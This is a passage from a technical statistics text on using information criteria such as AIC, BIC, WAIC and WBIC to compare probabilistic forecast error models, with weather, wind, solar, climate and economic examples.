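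Parameters shared across providers cause less trouble. If an analyst fits the same kind of error model to each of two providers separately, k is the same for both and the penalties cancel. The differences in AIC and BIC then both equal minus twice the difference in log-likelihood. If the analyst estimates one parameter, such as the degrees of freedom of a Student t distribution, from both sets of errors together, the overfitting is spread over both providers and roughly cancels if the two sets are alike. But testing whether the two providers have the same σ requires a joint likelihood for both series, because the two errors on any day are measured against the same outcome and are usually correlated.

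The hardest case is an error model that the analyst picked after trying many. Suppose that ten candidates each add one useless parameter to a basic model, and that these parameters are independent. In large samples, the best of the ten raises the log-likelihood of the past errors by 1.9 nats on average and lowers that of new errors by the same amount. Its improvement on past errors therefore overstates its improvement on new errors by 3.8 nats, but AIC subtracts only 1 because the model has only one extra parameter. Gerardos's criterion addresses this problem by raising the penalty with the number of candidates. An analyst comparing providers should at least try the same list of error models on each, because a longer list gives a provider an unfair advantage.

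| Parameter or choice | Addition to k |
|---|---|
| Provider's internal parameters, fixed before the outcomes | 0 |
| Bias, slope or spread fitted to the scored errors | 1 each |
| Spread fitted to an earlier year's errors | 0 |
| Provider's regression coefficients, fitted to the scored outcomes | 1 each |
| Choice of the best of many error models | No standard count, but more than 0 |

### Models in which the raw count misleads

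The raw count can be wrong even for parameters the analyst fitted. The usual example is a mixture model, such as one that describes temperature errors with one normal distribution for settled weather, another for storms, and a weight for how often each applies.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, study a mixture of two normal distributions, each with variance 1. It has three parameters, the weight and the two means. If the errors come from a single normal distribution, many parameter values describe it equally well. The two means can be equal, which makes the weight irrelevant, or one component can have zero weight, which makes its mean irrelevant. The log-likelihood then has ridges instead of a single peak, so a parabola can't approximate it, and the derivations of AIC and BIC both depend on that approximation. Statisticians call such models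 singular.

Drton and Plummer measured the effect by simulation. They drew 200 samples at each of six sizes from 50 to 100 and computed the marginal likelihood of the mixture for each sample. They then plotted twice the logarithm of its ratio to the likelihood of the true distribution against ln n. BIC's penalty implies a slope of −3 for three parameters. When the data came from a real mixture, with means of −2 and 2, the slope was −2.98. When they came from a single normal distribution, it was −1.62, close to the theoretical value of −1.5, which counts the three parameters as one and a half.

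BIC therefore penalizes the mixture too heavily. With 365 errors, it selects the mixture over a single normal distribution with an unknown mean only if the log-likelihood rises by at least 5.9 nats. By the leading terms of the correct approximation, a rise of 1.5 nats is enough. This makes BIC a poor guide to the probability of the mixture, although Drton and Plummer note that it still selects the true model in large samples for many singular problems.

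The correct penalty depends on the true distribution, which the analyst is trying to find. Drton and Plummer avoid this circularity with a criterion called sBIC, which averages the penalties that would apply under the candidate models, with weights based on the data. For regular models, sBIC equals BIC.

AIC also has problems with mixtures. The gain in fit from a useless second component does not follow a chi-squared distribution, and if the means can take any value, the gain keeps growing very slowly with the sample size. If the analyst also estimates each component's σ, the likelihood has no maximum, because centring one component on a single error and shrinking its σ towards zero makes the density there grow without bound. Software avoids this by setting a lower limit on σ, but the AIC it reports can then depend on that limit.

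**WAIC.** Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, analyses a replacement for AIC that does not count parameters. The analyst chooses a prior, computes the posterior distribution of the parameters θ, and measures how much the log density of each past error varies across it. On the AIC scale,

WAIC = −2 Σ log E[f(eᵢ | θ)] + 2 Σ Var[log f(eᵢ | θ)]

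where the mean E and the variance Var are over the posterior, and the sums are over the errors eᵢ. The second sum takes the place of k.

For an unknown bias with a known σ of 2 °C, a flat prior and 100 errors, that sum averages 0.995, close to the raw count of 1. If the analyst uses a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the data have little effect on the estimate and the sum falls to about 0.2, so the bias counts as about a fifth of a parameter.

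Watanabe proved that in large samples WAIC is equivalent to leave-one-out cross-validation with Bayesian predictions, for both regular and singular models. His proof assumes independent observations, so WAIC does not solve the problem of correlated errors.

**WBIC.** *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) does the same for BIC. WBIC is the average negative log-likelihood over a posterior flattened by raising the likelihood to the power 1/ln n. In a regular model, the log-likelihood averages about k/2 below its peak under the ordinary posterior. Flattening multiplies that gap by ln n, which gives BIC's penalty of (k/2) ln n. In a singular model the gap is smaller, so WBIC's penalty is too, and the analyst doesn't need to know the true distribution to compute it.

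Watanabe tested WBIC on regressions that predict six outcomes from six inputs through a limited number of factors, each a combination of the inputs. An analyst could use such a regression to correct forecasts for six stations together. With six factors, the model's two matrices contain 72 numbers, but in theory these count as only 34 parameters when the true model has three factors. In 100 simulated samples of 500 observations, WBIC chose the three-factor model every time.

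With the usual priors, both WAIC and WBIC penalise singular models less than the raw parameter count would. Watanabe considers this good for prediction when no finite model is true, but it makes both criteria less reliable at identifying a true model.

The raw count is also ambiguous when parameters have a distribution of their own. Suppose that an analyst models the biases of 50 stations as draws from one normal distribution, and all stations share one σ. The model has 53 parameters if the analyst counts the 50 biases, σ, and the mean and variance of the biases, but only three if the analyst integrates the biases out of the likelihood. Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Prior-based Bayesian information criterion*, argue that three is correct for BIC, because BIC approximates a marginal likelihood. For AIC, the count depends on which stations the predictions are for. The integrated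 likelihood suits predictions for new stations, while predictions for the same 50 stations use the estimated biases and have to allow for the error in each.

### Correlated errors

Adding up log densities treats the errors as independent, but errors in neighbouring hours usually aren't.

If an analyst enters every error twice, every difference in log-likelihood doubles, although there is no new information. AIC's penalty stays the same and BIC's rises by only 2 ln 2 for two parameters, so both criteria make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

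Correlated errors have a similar effect to copied observations, but a milder one. Suppose that each hourly error is 0.8 times the previous one plus independent noise, and that the forecasts have no bias. The mean of a year's 8,760 errors then varies as much as the mean of about 973 independent errors, a ninth as many. If the likelihood treats the errors as independent, adding a bias parameter raises the log-likelihood by 4.5 nats on average, instead of the 0.5 expected if they really were independent. AIC then wrongly includes the bias parameter 64% of the time instead of 16%, and BIC 32% instead of 0.3%.

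Replacing 8,760 with 973 in BIC's penalty raises the rate of false findings to 38%, because it lowers the penalty but leaves the log-likelihood inflated. If the analyst also divides the gain in log-likelihood by nine, the rate falls to 0.9%.

*An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) reports the same kind of distortion in samples that contain repeated observations. The p-values of a likelihood-ratio test on two unrelated variables should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They were when the test used the effective sample size, but not when it used the nominal one. The study's version of BIC therefore uses the effective size in both the fit and the penalty.

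A better remedy is a likelihood that includes the correlation. Jewson writes it with the covariance matrix Σ of the errors:

log L = −½ ln((2π)ⁿ det Σ) − ½ eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

where e is the list of all n errors. He considers Σ straightforward to calculate when evaluating a forecast, since the errors are known. That is too optimistic for a single series. For 365 daily errors, Σ has 66,795 distinct entries, and one year of data cannot estimate them separately. Analysts therefore assume a simple pattern. If each error depends only on the one before, two parameters are enough, σ and the correlation φ between neighbouring errors. Both count towards k, and AIC then needs no other change.

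The sum of separate log densities scores each forecast on its own. When the model includes the correlation, the joint likelihood scores the whole series and in effect corrects each forecast using the previous error.

The ranking of forecasts can depend on how correlation is treated, a question Jewson left open. Suppose provider A's hourly errors have a σ of 2 °C and a φ of 0.8, while provider B's have a σ of 1.5 °C and no correlation. B is better by 0.29 nats an hour with separate log densities, but A is better by 0.22 with the joint likelihood, because knowing A's last error reduces the σ of its next one to 1.2 °C.

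Which ranking is right depends on when the user learns the forecast errors. Someone who receives all of tomorrow's hourly forecasts today has to use the one o'clock forecast before knowing the error at noon, so B is the better choice. But someone who forecasts one hour ahead and sees each outcome immediately can use the errors to correct A's forecasts, and will then do better with A.

In this example, ignoring correlation gives forecasts with correlated errors less credit than they deserve, whereas Jewson argued that it gives them more. Ignoring correlation always exaggerates the weight of the evidence here, because it treats a lucky or unlucky week as 168 separate successes or failures. The mean log score is still a fair estimate of how well the forecasts do one at a time, but the total log score overstates how firmly the data support that estimate. Naive standard errors for score differences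 are too small for the same reason.

### Overlapping horizons and nearby stations

Errors in economic forecasts are correlated because institutions forecast growth for the same year many times, and one surprise late in that year affects the errors of all those forecasts. The German data in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* contain 1,307 errors but cover only about 32 years. In the paper's simplified model of growth, two errors are independent if the periods between forecast and target do not overlap. Errors for the same year therefore form a cluster. With forecasts up to two years ahead, neighbouring clusters are correlated too.

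A simple formula shows how much information such clusters hold. For c clusters of m errors, with a correlation of ρ between any two errors in a cluster, the effective sample size for a common mean is

cm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*Estimating Bayes factors from minimal summary statistics* (2019) gives this formula for repeated measurements of the same people. The result is the total number of errors when ρ is 0 and the number of clusters when ρ is 1. If ρ were 0.5 in the German data, the 1,307 errors would count as about 62 independent ones, even without allowing for the correlation between years.

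Errors at nearby stations can add even less information. *Lecture 7* (Berger, 2012) gives the effective size of a single cluster of n observations with correlation ρ as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). If the errors at 100 stations on one day have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they carry as much information about a common bias as 3.3 independent errors would. Adding more stations hardly helps, since the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive. Negative correlation can make the effective size larger than n.

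### What n means in BIC

*The Effective Sample Size* (Berger, Bayarri and Pericchi, 2014) points out that sample size is well defined for independent single numbers, but not for correlated data or for observations that are lists of numbers. In the derivation of BIC, the ln n term reflects how fast the peak of the likelihood narrows as observations are added. This suggests that for other kinds of data, n should be the number of independent observations that would narrow the peak as much.

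The effective number of observations can differ between parameters. In the hourly example, 8,760 correlated errors are equivalent to about 973 independent errors for estimating the bias, but about 1,920 for estimating σ.

The effective sample size can differ between parameters even when the errors are uncorrelated. Suppose an analyst has 365 independent daily errors from each of 50 stations, which are also independent of each other, and fits a separate bias for each station and one σ for all. Only 365 errors inform each bias, while all 18,250 inform σ. Bayarri and colleagues call using the larger number for every parameter a common mistake. Here it would raise the penalty for the 50 biases from 295 to 491, which could easily reverse the choice between separate biases and none. Their criterion, PBIC, uses a separate effective sample size for each parameter and keeps the prior term that BIC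 drops.

For grouped data, the right n for BIC depends on whether the effect varies between groups or within them. *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) describes a simulation by Lorah and Womack in which BIC worked well with the number of groups for effects between groups, and with the total number of observations for effects within them. By that rule, an analyst should set n to the number of stations when testing whether coastal stations have a larger bias than inland ones, and to the total number of errors when testing the effect of each day's cloud cover.

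The exact value of n does not always matter. Dividing n by nine lowers ln n by 2.2 however long the series is, and BIC already omits constants of that size. The definition of n matters more when information accumulates more slowly than data.

In an example from Findley's *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC*, translated here into forecasting, a provider has a bias of θ/√i on day i, and its errors have a known standard deviation of 1 °C. If θ is nonzero but smaller than 1 °C in absolute value, BIC wrongly selects the model with no bias as the data grow. Bayarri and colleagues attribute this failure to counting every day equally in n. Because the bias shrinks, later errors contain little information about θ, and ten years of daily errors contain only about as much as nine errors from the first day. Berger notes that the inconsistency disappears when the penalty uses this effective sample size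 instead of the number of days.

### The same outcomes, dates and scale

AIC or BIC values can be compared only if the log-likelihoods are calculated from the same data, including the same version of each outcome. For example, if one analyst scores GDP forecasts against the first published figures and another uses the revised figures, their results are not comparable.

The analyst should also use only dates for which every provider issued a forecast. With a mean log score of 2.1 nats, a provider that misses 15 days of the year has an AIC about 63 lower than it would otherwise have, because the sum has fewer terms. Dividing by the number of forecasts removes that advantage, but the comparison can still be unfair because the missing days may have been harder to forecast. An error model that uses the previous day's error has no density for the first day, so the analyst must either specify one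 or drop that day for all models.

Finally, the densities must be on the same scale. Suppose two providers issue the same temperature forecasts for a year, one in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. The root mean square error is 2 °C, which is 3.6 °F. An analyst who fits a normal error model with mean zero to each gets an AIC of 1,544 for the first and 1,973 for the second. The gap of 429 comes entirely from the change of unit, which lowers the second provider's log density by 0.59 nats a day. AIC doubles the total over 365 days. Multiplying each density per °F by 1.8 converts it to a density per °C and removes the gap. For a 100-megawatt wind farm, stating errors as a fraction of capacity instead of in megawatts lowers the AIC by 3,362 over 365 forecasts.

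Taking logarithms of the outcomes also changes their scale, but by a factor that differs from one outcome to the next. In *AIC for lognormal model* (2006), a thread on a mailing list for the statistical software R, someone reports an AIC of 19,760 for a linear model and −7,862 for the same model fitted to the logarithm of the outcome. The reply explains that the second figure describes the logged data and must be converted. *Comparing additive and multiplicative regressions using AIC in R* shows the conversion, which adds twice the sum of the logarithms of the outcomes to the second figure.

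Software can create a false gap in AIC or BIC even when the units agree. For a normal model, minus twice the maximised log-likelihood includes the constant n + n ln(2π), but some programs leave it out, according to *AIC calculations*. With 365 errors, the constant is 1,036. It cancels when the same program fits two normal models, but not when an analyst compares a normal model from a program that omits it with a Student t model from a program that reports the full likelihood.

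AIC and BIC values are also not comparable between a model that gives an observation a probability and one that gives it a density. For example, a rainfall model may give a probability to a completely dry day and a density to every positive amount. An analyst can compare it with other models of that form, but not with a normal distribution, which gives dry days a density, because changing the units from millimetres would change that density but not the probability.

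## Choosing an error model and deciding whether a forecast adds information

Once the outcomes, dates and scale agree, an analyst can compare error models that have different numbers of parameters. With 365 errors, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to improve the AIC, and by more than 2.95 to improve the BIC. The same calculation can show whether a forecast is worth using, and whether a second provider's forecasts add anything to the first provider's.

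### What an extra parameter can gain

A common starting point is a normal distribution with constant bias and spread. An analyst can let the bias or spread vary with the season, the lead time or the forecast itself, or change the shape of the distribution. The simplest seasonal pattern is one harmonic, a sine and a cosine with a period of a year, which adds two parameters.

The table gives the average gain over 365 independent errors with a spread of about 2 °C, assuming the effect is real. It excludes the extra gain of roughly half a nat per parameter that comes from fitting noise.

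| Change to the model | Extra parameters | Size of the real effect | Gain in log-likelihood | Gain needed (AIC / BIC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | 1 | 0.3 °C | 4.1 | 1 / 2.95 |
| Seasonal bias | 2 | 0.5 °C either side of the mean | 5.6 | 2 / 5.9 |
| Seasonal spread | 2 | 20% either side of the mean | 7.3 | 2 / 5.9 |
| Student t in place of normal | 1 | 10 degrees of freedom | 3.4 | 1 / 2.95 |
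| Skewed in place of normal | 1 | Skewness of 0.3 | 2.7 | 1 / 2.95 |
| Laplace in place of normal | 0 | Errors follow a Laplace distribution | 26 | 0 / 0 |

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal. Both distributions have two parameters, a centre and a scale, so AIC and BIC penalise them equally and their ranking depends only on the log-likelihood. If the errors are normal, the Laplace model's log-likelihood over the year is 18 nats lower than the normal model's.

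The Student t distribution has one more parameter than the normal, its degrees of freedom, which sets how heavy the tails are. With 20 degrees of freedom, the gain over a normal model is only 0.8 nats a year, so a year of daily errors is enough to detect only fairly heavy tails.

A t distribution can also arise without an extra parameter. *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (2015) considers a linear regression with normal errors, used to correct new forecasts. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimated coefficients widens the density forecast, and allowing for uncertainty in the spread turns it into a t distribution. The sample size fixes the degrees of freedom, so the analyst does not have to estimate them.

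### Error models for wind and solar power

Solar power forecasts provide a clear example of errors that are not normally distributed. In *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting*, Danner and de Meer (2026) studied day-ahead forecasts for two small solar installations in the United States. For the one in Nevada, they fitted normal, Student t and generalised hyperbolic distributions separately at each daytime lead time. Goodness-of-fit tests rejected the normal at all ten lead times from 10 to 19 hours. The Student t and the generalised hyperbolic, which allows both skewness and heavy tails, fitted much better.

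These tests do not show which of the two better distributions to use, because their p-values do not penalise extra parameters. The generalised hyperbolic has five parameters and the t has three, so at each lead time its log-likelihood must exceed the t's by more than 2 nats to give a lower AIC, and by more than about 5.9 nats to give a lower BIC with a year of errors. The standard versions of the tests are also too lenient when an analyst fits the distribution to the same errors, although that only strengthens the case against the normal.

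Wind power errors often depend on the forecast itself. In *A Conditional Model of Wind Power Forecast Errors*, Wang, Shen and Liu (2017) model how the error distribution changes with the forecast value. *Probabilistic Spatiotemporal Modeling of Day-Ahead Wind Power Generation with Input-Warped Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives one reason for this dependence. On a calm day the forecast is close to zero and production cannot be negative, so the errors average above zero. A constant bias term cannot correct this. The errors were slightly right-skewed at about 87% of locations, and the study treats them as approximately normal. Whether that approximation is adequate depends on the sample size. Modelling a skewness of 0.3 raises the log-likelihood by 2.7 nats over a year of independent daily errors and by 27 over ten years.

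An error model can sometimes let the spread vary without extra parameters. Elkantassi, Kalligiannaki and Tempone, in *Probabilistic wind power forecasting models*, model Uruguay's wind power as a random path that keeps returning towards the forecast. The form of the equation makes the random movements shrink to zero as production approaches zero or full capacity, so this effect doesn't need a fitted coefficient.

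They then used AIC and BIC to test whether the speed of return should change with lead time. The model with a constant speed has three parameters and a log-likelihood of 24,128. The model with a linearly declining speed has four parameters and a log-likelihood of 24,139. This gain of 11 nats lowers AIC by 20 and BIC by 16, so the linear model is better by both criteria. Their BIC values imply an n of about 400, which matches the number of daily forecasts. Setting n to the number of hours, roughly 10,000, would raise the gain BIC requires from 3.0 to 4.6 nats and would not change the choice.

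If the larger of two nested models has the lower log-likelihood, the fitting software has missed the maximum. This happened with two other candidates in the same comparison. One made the speed a power of lead time and had a log-likelihood of 18,469. Setting its exponent to zero gives the constant model, so its true maximum cannot be below the constant model's 24,128. The other made the speed a ratio and had a log-likelihood of 24,044, but it can come arbitrarily close to the constant model, so a better fit was available there too.

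### A year of forecasts for Heathrow

The most direct use of AIC to build up an error model step by step is Jewson's *Improving probabilistic weather forecasts using seasonally varying calibration parameters* (2004). He took ECMWF forecasts of daily average temperature at London Heathrow for the 365 days of 2002, each an ensemble of 51 runs. His baseline was the regression on the ensemble mean described earlier, with normal errors:

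Tᵢ ~ N(α + βmᵢ, γ)

Here Tᵢ is the temperature on day i, mᵢ is the ensemble mean, α corrects the bias, β rescales the forecast and γ sets the spread. Both Tᵢ and mᵢ are anomalies, with the normal seasonal cycle in the mean and variability already removed.

Jewson then let each parameter vary over the year with one harmonic, or let the spread depend on the ensemble's spread. He fitted every version by maximum likelihood at each lead time and compared their AIC scores. The table adds how much each version had to improve the log-likelihood to beat the baseline under AIC and under BIC, which he did not use.

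| Version | k | Gain needed (AIC / BIC) | Result under AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline regression | 3 | – | – |
| Spread depends on ensemble spread | 4 | 1 / 2.95 | Small benefit at all lead times |
| Seasonal bias | 5 | 2 / 5.9 | Large benefit |
| Seasonal slope | 5 | 2 / 5.9 | No real benefit |
| Seasonal spread | 5 | 2 / 5.9 | Small benefit at short lead times |
| Seasonal bias, slope and spread | 9 | 6 / 17.7 | More than the three separate benefits combined |
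| All of these, with a seasonal link to ensemble spread | 12 | 9 / 26.5 | Slightly better again at most lead times |

Correcting for seasonal bias accounted for most of the improvement. At short lead times the correction was smallest in spring and largest in autumn, and at longer lead times the pattern reversed. Combining the additions also improved the model by more than the sum of their separate gains, perhaps because removing a seasonal bias makes seasonal changes in the remaining scatter easier to see. An analyst who tests one addition at a time can miss this extra gain.

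Ensemble spread helped much less than many meteorologists had hoped. In a later paper from 2004, Jewson checked whether he had used it in the wrong way. He tried four formulas linking the spread to the forecast uncertainty. All four had the same number of parameters, so he could compare their likelihoods directly. The formulas produced visibly different uncertainties but almost the same small gain.

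Jewson explains that the calibrated uncertainty varied little from day to day, and a simple calculation supports this. If the true σ varies around its mean with a standard deviation of c times that mean, then knowing it exactly gains about nc² nats over n daily forecasts. The gain is 3.7 nats a year when c is 10% and 0.9 when c is 5%, and the second is too little to justify an extra parameter under AIC. Jewson adds that the likelihood mostly reflects the centre of the distribution, so the ensemble spread might be more useful under a score that put more weight on the tails. He found no significant benefit in tests on new data and recommended a constant variance as the practical choice. Replacing the normal distribution with a more flexible shape had not helped at all.

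Jewson wrote that he "wouldn't disagree" with anyone who said that fitting 12 parameters to 365 weakly correlated pairs of forecasts and observations was "flirting with overfitting". He relied on AIC to compensate, and expected the results to carry over to new data. At one lead time, the algorithm failed to find a convincing maximum for the largest model. He declined to try more harmonics on so little data.

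Correlation between daily errors is a bigger problem than the number of parameters. With 12 parameters and 365 observations, AICc exceeds AIC by only 0.9. But Jewson's likelihood treated the daily errors as independent when they were weakly positively correlated. If the correlation from one day to the next were 0.3, the two parameters of a useless seasonal bias term would overfit by 3.7 nats on average, and AIC would subtract only 2. Jewson doubted that correlation would change his conclusions qualitatively, which is reasonable for the large gain from seasonal bias but less so for the small gains.

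One year of data includes each season only once, so it cannot test whether a seasonal bias returns, and no AIC or BIC penalty can make up for that. A bias in autumn 2002 could reflect that autumn's weather. It could also reflect a change to the forecasting system during the year, which Jewson could not rule out.

Later work with several years of data supports him. *Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of correcting ECMWF temperature forecasts at stations across central Europe. One method refitted a model every day to the latest 40 days. The others also used earlier years, including one whose coefficients vary smoothly over the calendar year. The methods that used earlier years predicted better at stations in plains, foothills and mountains, and were usually better even after ECMWF had changed its forecasting system.

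The likely reason is estimation error, which adds a loss of about k/(2n) nats per new forecast when k coefficients are fitted to n days. The loss is 0.05 nats for four coefficients fitted to 40 days, but only about 0.003 nats for twelve seasonal coefficients fitted to five years.

### When to ignore a forecast

Leaving a parameter out can also mean ignoring a forecast. Climate models predict a change from present conditions, but if the models disagree widely, their average may be less accurate than a forecast of no change. *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2010) uses BIC to choose between the average and no change.

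Suppose that n independent climate models predict changes with mean m and variance s², where s² is the average squared deviation from m. The authors assume that the models scatter around the true change. Using the forecast means fitting two parameters, the mean m and variance s² of a normal distribution. Ignoring it means fixing the mean at zero and fitting only the variance, which is then s² + m².

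For a normal distribution at its maximum, the log-likelihood is −(n/2)(ln 2π + ln σ̂² + 1), where σ̂² is the fitted variance. The gain from using the forecast is therefore

(n/2) ln(1 + m²/s²)

Setting this equal to the gain needed, ½ ln n for BIC and 1 for AIC, gives the thresholds for the ratio of the predicted change to the spread:

BIC: m/s > √(n^(1/n) − 1)

AIC: m/s > √(e^(2/n) − 1)

With 10 models, the thresholds are 0.509 for BIC and 0.47 for AIC. They are close because the penalty per parameter is ln 10, about 2.3, for BIC and 2 for AIC. AICc, which suits such a small sample better, gives a stricter threshold of 0.62.

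Jewson and Hawkins compare their 0.509 with a threshold of 0.73 from their own earlier simulations. They conclude that BIC would use the forecast for smaller predicted changes than the simulations would. But the two ratios have different denominators. The simulations, in *Improving Uncertain Climate Forecasts Using a New Minimum Mean Square Error Estimator* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2009), divide the change by the standard error of the ensemble mean, which is smaller than the spread of the models by a factor of √n. With 10 models, the thresholds need multiplying by 3.16 before anyone can compare them:

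| Criterion | Threshold relative to the spread | Threshold relative to the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0.47 | 1.49 |
| BIC | 0.509 | 1.61 |
| AICc | 0.62 | 1.95 |

On the same scale, BIC's threshold is more than twice 0.73, so the comparison points the other way.

The figure of 0.73 also belongs to a different comparison, as the point at which ignoring the forecast becomes worse than damping it, or shrinking it part of the way towards zero. The choice between ignoring the forecast and using it in full changes at a ratio of exactly 1, where the squared error from assuming no change equals the variance of the ensemble mean.

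Even 1 and 1.61 are not directly comparable, because the simulations use the true change and BIC uses the estimated one. Sampling error adds 1 to the squared ratio on average, so a true ratio of 1 corresponds to an estimated ratio of about √2, or 1.41. AIC's threshold approaches √2 in large ensembles. BIC's threshold keeps rising with n, so BIC increasingly rejects forecasts that would have reduced the squared error.

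Damping keeps a fraction of the predicted change rather than all or none of it. *Improving the expected accuracy of forecasts of future climate* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2009) gives the best fraction as d²/(d² + V), where d is the true change and V is the variance of the ensemble mean. Maximising the expected log-likelihood gives the same fraction as minimising the squared error. With the true values of d and V, the damped forecast is better than either ignoring the forecast or using it in full. In practice the analyst has to estimate d and V. In the simulations with estimated values, ignoring the forecast was still best at very low ratios, and using it in full was best at ratios above about 2.

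For UK winter rainfall, Jewson and Hawkins used 14 models, which gives a BIC threshold of 0.455. Assuming a correlation of 0.75 between the models' errors, the predicted change did not pass the threshold until about 2025. They allowed for this correlation by increasing the ensemble's variance, then treated the models as independent. By the formula for clustered errors, 14 models with that correlation provide only as much information about the mean as 1.3 independent models, so a large-sample criterion such as BIC is poorly justified here.

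The paper accepts on physical grounds that rainfall will change, so ignoring the forecast does not mean denying the change. The only question is whether the models estimate the change well enough to improve a prediction. Because the aim is prediction, AIC or AICc is more suitable than BIC.

### Does a second provider add anything?

An analyst who already has forecasts from provider A may want to know whether provider B's are worth having too. A's forecasts encompass B's if B's contain no useful information about the outcome that A's lack. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) traces the idea to econometric work of the 1980s. The usual method, which *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) sets out in general form, is to regress the outcomes y on both sets of forecasts:

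y = a + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + ε

Here f₁ is A's forecast, f₂ is B's, and A encompasses B if b₂ is zero. The analyst fits the regression with and without f₂. Both versions should include the intercept a and the slope b₁, because otherwise adding f₂ may improve the fit by correcting a bias that the analyst could have corrected using A's record alone.

With normal errors, adding B raises the log-likelihood by n/2 times the logarithm of the ratio of the residual variance without B to the residual variance with it. B adds one parameter, so it passes AIC if the residual variance falls by a fraction greater than 1 − e^(−2/n), and BIC if it falls by more than 1 − n^(−1/n). At n = 365 these thresholds are 0.55% and 1.6%. If the residual standard deviation with A alone is 2 °C, B needs to reduce it by only 0.005 °C for AIC or 0.016 °C for BIC. Passing is evidence that B contains information that A lacks, but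 that information may have little practical value. With 45 quarterly forecasts the thresholds rise to 4.3% and 8.1%. All these figures assume independent errors.

Yes-or-no events need a different form of regression. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) fits a probit regression, which predicts the probability of a recession from the log-odds of two probability forecasts. A coefficient of zero on one forecast again means that it adds no information beyond the other.

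### Why the worse provider can still help

Encompassing differs from accuracy. Suppose both providers are unbiased, A's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C and B's have one of 2 °C. If the two weights must sum to one, the weight on B that minimises the error variance is

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations for A and B, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The weight is zero only if ρ equals σ₁/σ₂, here 0.75.

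| Correlation between errors | Best weight on B | Fall in error variance compared with A alone | Enough at n = 365? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 7.7% | AIC and BIC |
| 0.67 | 0.11 | 1.1% | AIC only |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.9 | −0.53 | 10.6% | AIC and BIC |

When the correlation between the providers' errors is low, B's errors partly cancel A's. When it is very high, the providers make mostly the same errors, but B's are larger, so the gap between the two forecasts indicates the direction of A's error. Giving B a negative weight uses that gap to correct A, but the correction depends on the correlation staying high.

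The weight is therefore a poor measure of a forecast's quality. Elkantassi and colleagues combined the forecasts of two Uruguayan companies and estimated a weight of about 0.9 on one of them. They took this as a sign that its forecasts were better, but many combinations of accuracy and correlation could produce the same weight. To find out whether the other company's forecasts add information, an analyst would fix the weight at 1, refit the model to the same days and compare the AIC of the two fits.

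### Choosing among several forecasts

With more than two providers, the analyst can run a regression for every possible subset and choose the one with the lowest AIC or BIC. Swanson and Zeng (1997), in *Choosing Among Competing Econometric Forecasts*, tested this on simulated series with three forecasts each, which gives seven subsets. They compared both criteria with a simple average, a regression on all three forecasts, and t-tests that drop insignificant forecasts. BIC had the lowest mean squared error on new data in 10 of 16 settings, the simple average in 5, the full regression in 1 and AIC in none. But the simple average had the lowest mean absolute percentage error in 12 of the 16.

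Many of the differences were small. In the first setting, the mean squared errors were 1.043 for BIC, 1.046 for the average and 1.061 for AIC. With only 100 forecasts to estimate the weights from, a stricter penalty avoids some useless weights. Swanson and Zeng left open why BIC did so much better than AIC. They were also more cautious in the abstract of the published version (Swanson and Zeng, 2001) than in the draft, calling BIC "potentially useful" and saying that further investigation was warranted.

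They then applied the methods to nine US economic variables, with 45 quarterly forecasts from each of three sources: a linear model, an adaptive model that could include a neural network, and the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. In one form of the regression, BIC selected a single source for every variable: the linear model for two, the adaptive model for four, and the professional forecasts for three, including real GNP. The t-tests kept a mixture of professional and model forecasts for eight of the nine.

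The t-tests worked poorly because the forecasts were similar. Each test measures what one forecast adds to all the others, so if two are nearly identical, both can look useless even when the analyst needs one of them. Comparing subsets avoids this because some subsets include one of the two forecasts without the other. But the number of subsets roughly doubles with each new provider and reaches 1,023 with ten, so the analyst is again searching a long list with a penalty meant for a short one.

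The timing of the forecasts can also decide the result. Professional forecasters who answer in the middle of a quarter already know some of that quarter's data. A provider that issues its forecasts later may appear to add information only because it had more data.

### Combining forecasts with Akaike weights

An analyst can average the forecasts of several models, using the Akaike weights described earlier, instead of choosing one. The combined point forecast is the sum of each model's forecast times its weight, and the combined density forecast is the same weighted sum of the models' densities.

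In the earlier example, the model with a bias parameter had an Akaike weight of 73%. If the errors have a spread of 2 °C, the estimated bias is 0.21 °C, and the combined forecast shifts by 0.15 °C instead of by the full 0.21 °C or not at all. The damping formula of Jewson and Hawkins, with estimates in place of the true values, would keep 80% of the correction. Both methods reduce the damage from choosing the wrong model when the evidence is weak.

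There is some evidence that this works. According to Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, Kolassa found in 2011 that combining exponential smoothing forecasts with weights from AIC, AICc or BIC was more accurate than selecting one model by the same criterion. (Exponential smoothing is a family of methods that give recent observations more weight.)

Akaike weights are much less suitable for combining providers. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) writes them in a form that shows why. With normal errors, each forecast's weight is proportional to

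e^(−k) σ̂^(−n)

where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of its errors. Because n is an exponent, a small difference in accuracy becomes a huge difference in weight. If two providers have the same k and one has a σ̂ that is 1% larger, it gets a weight of only 3% after 365 forecasts. In the example with standard deviations of 1.5 °C and 2 °C, B's weight is less than 10⁻⁴⁵. Yet if the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the best weight on B is 0.23.

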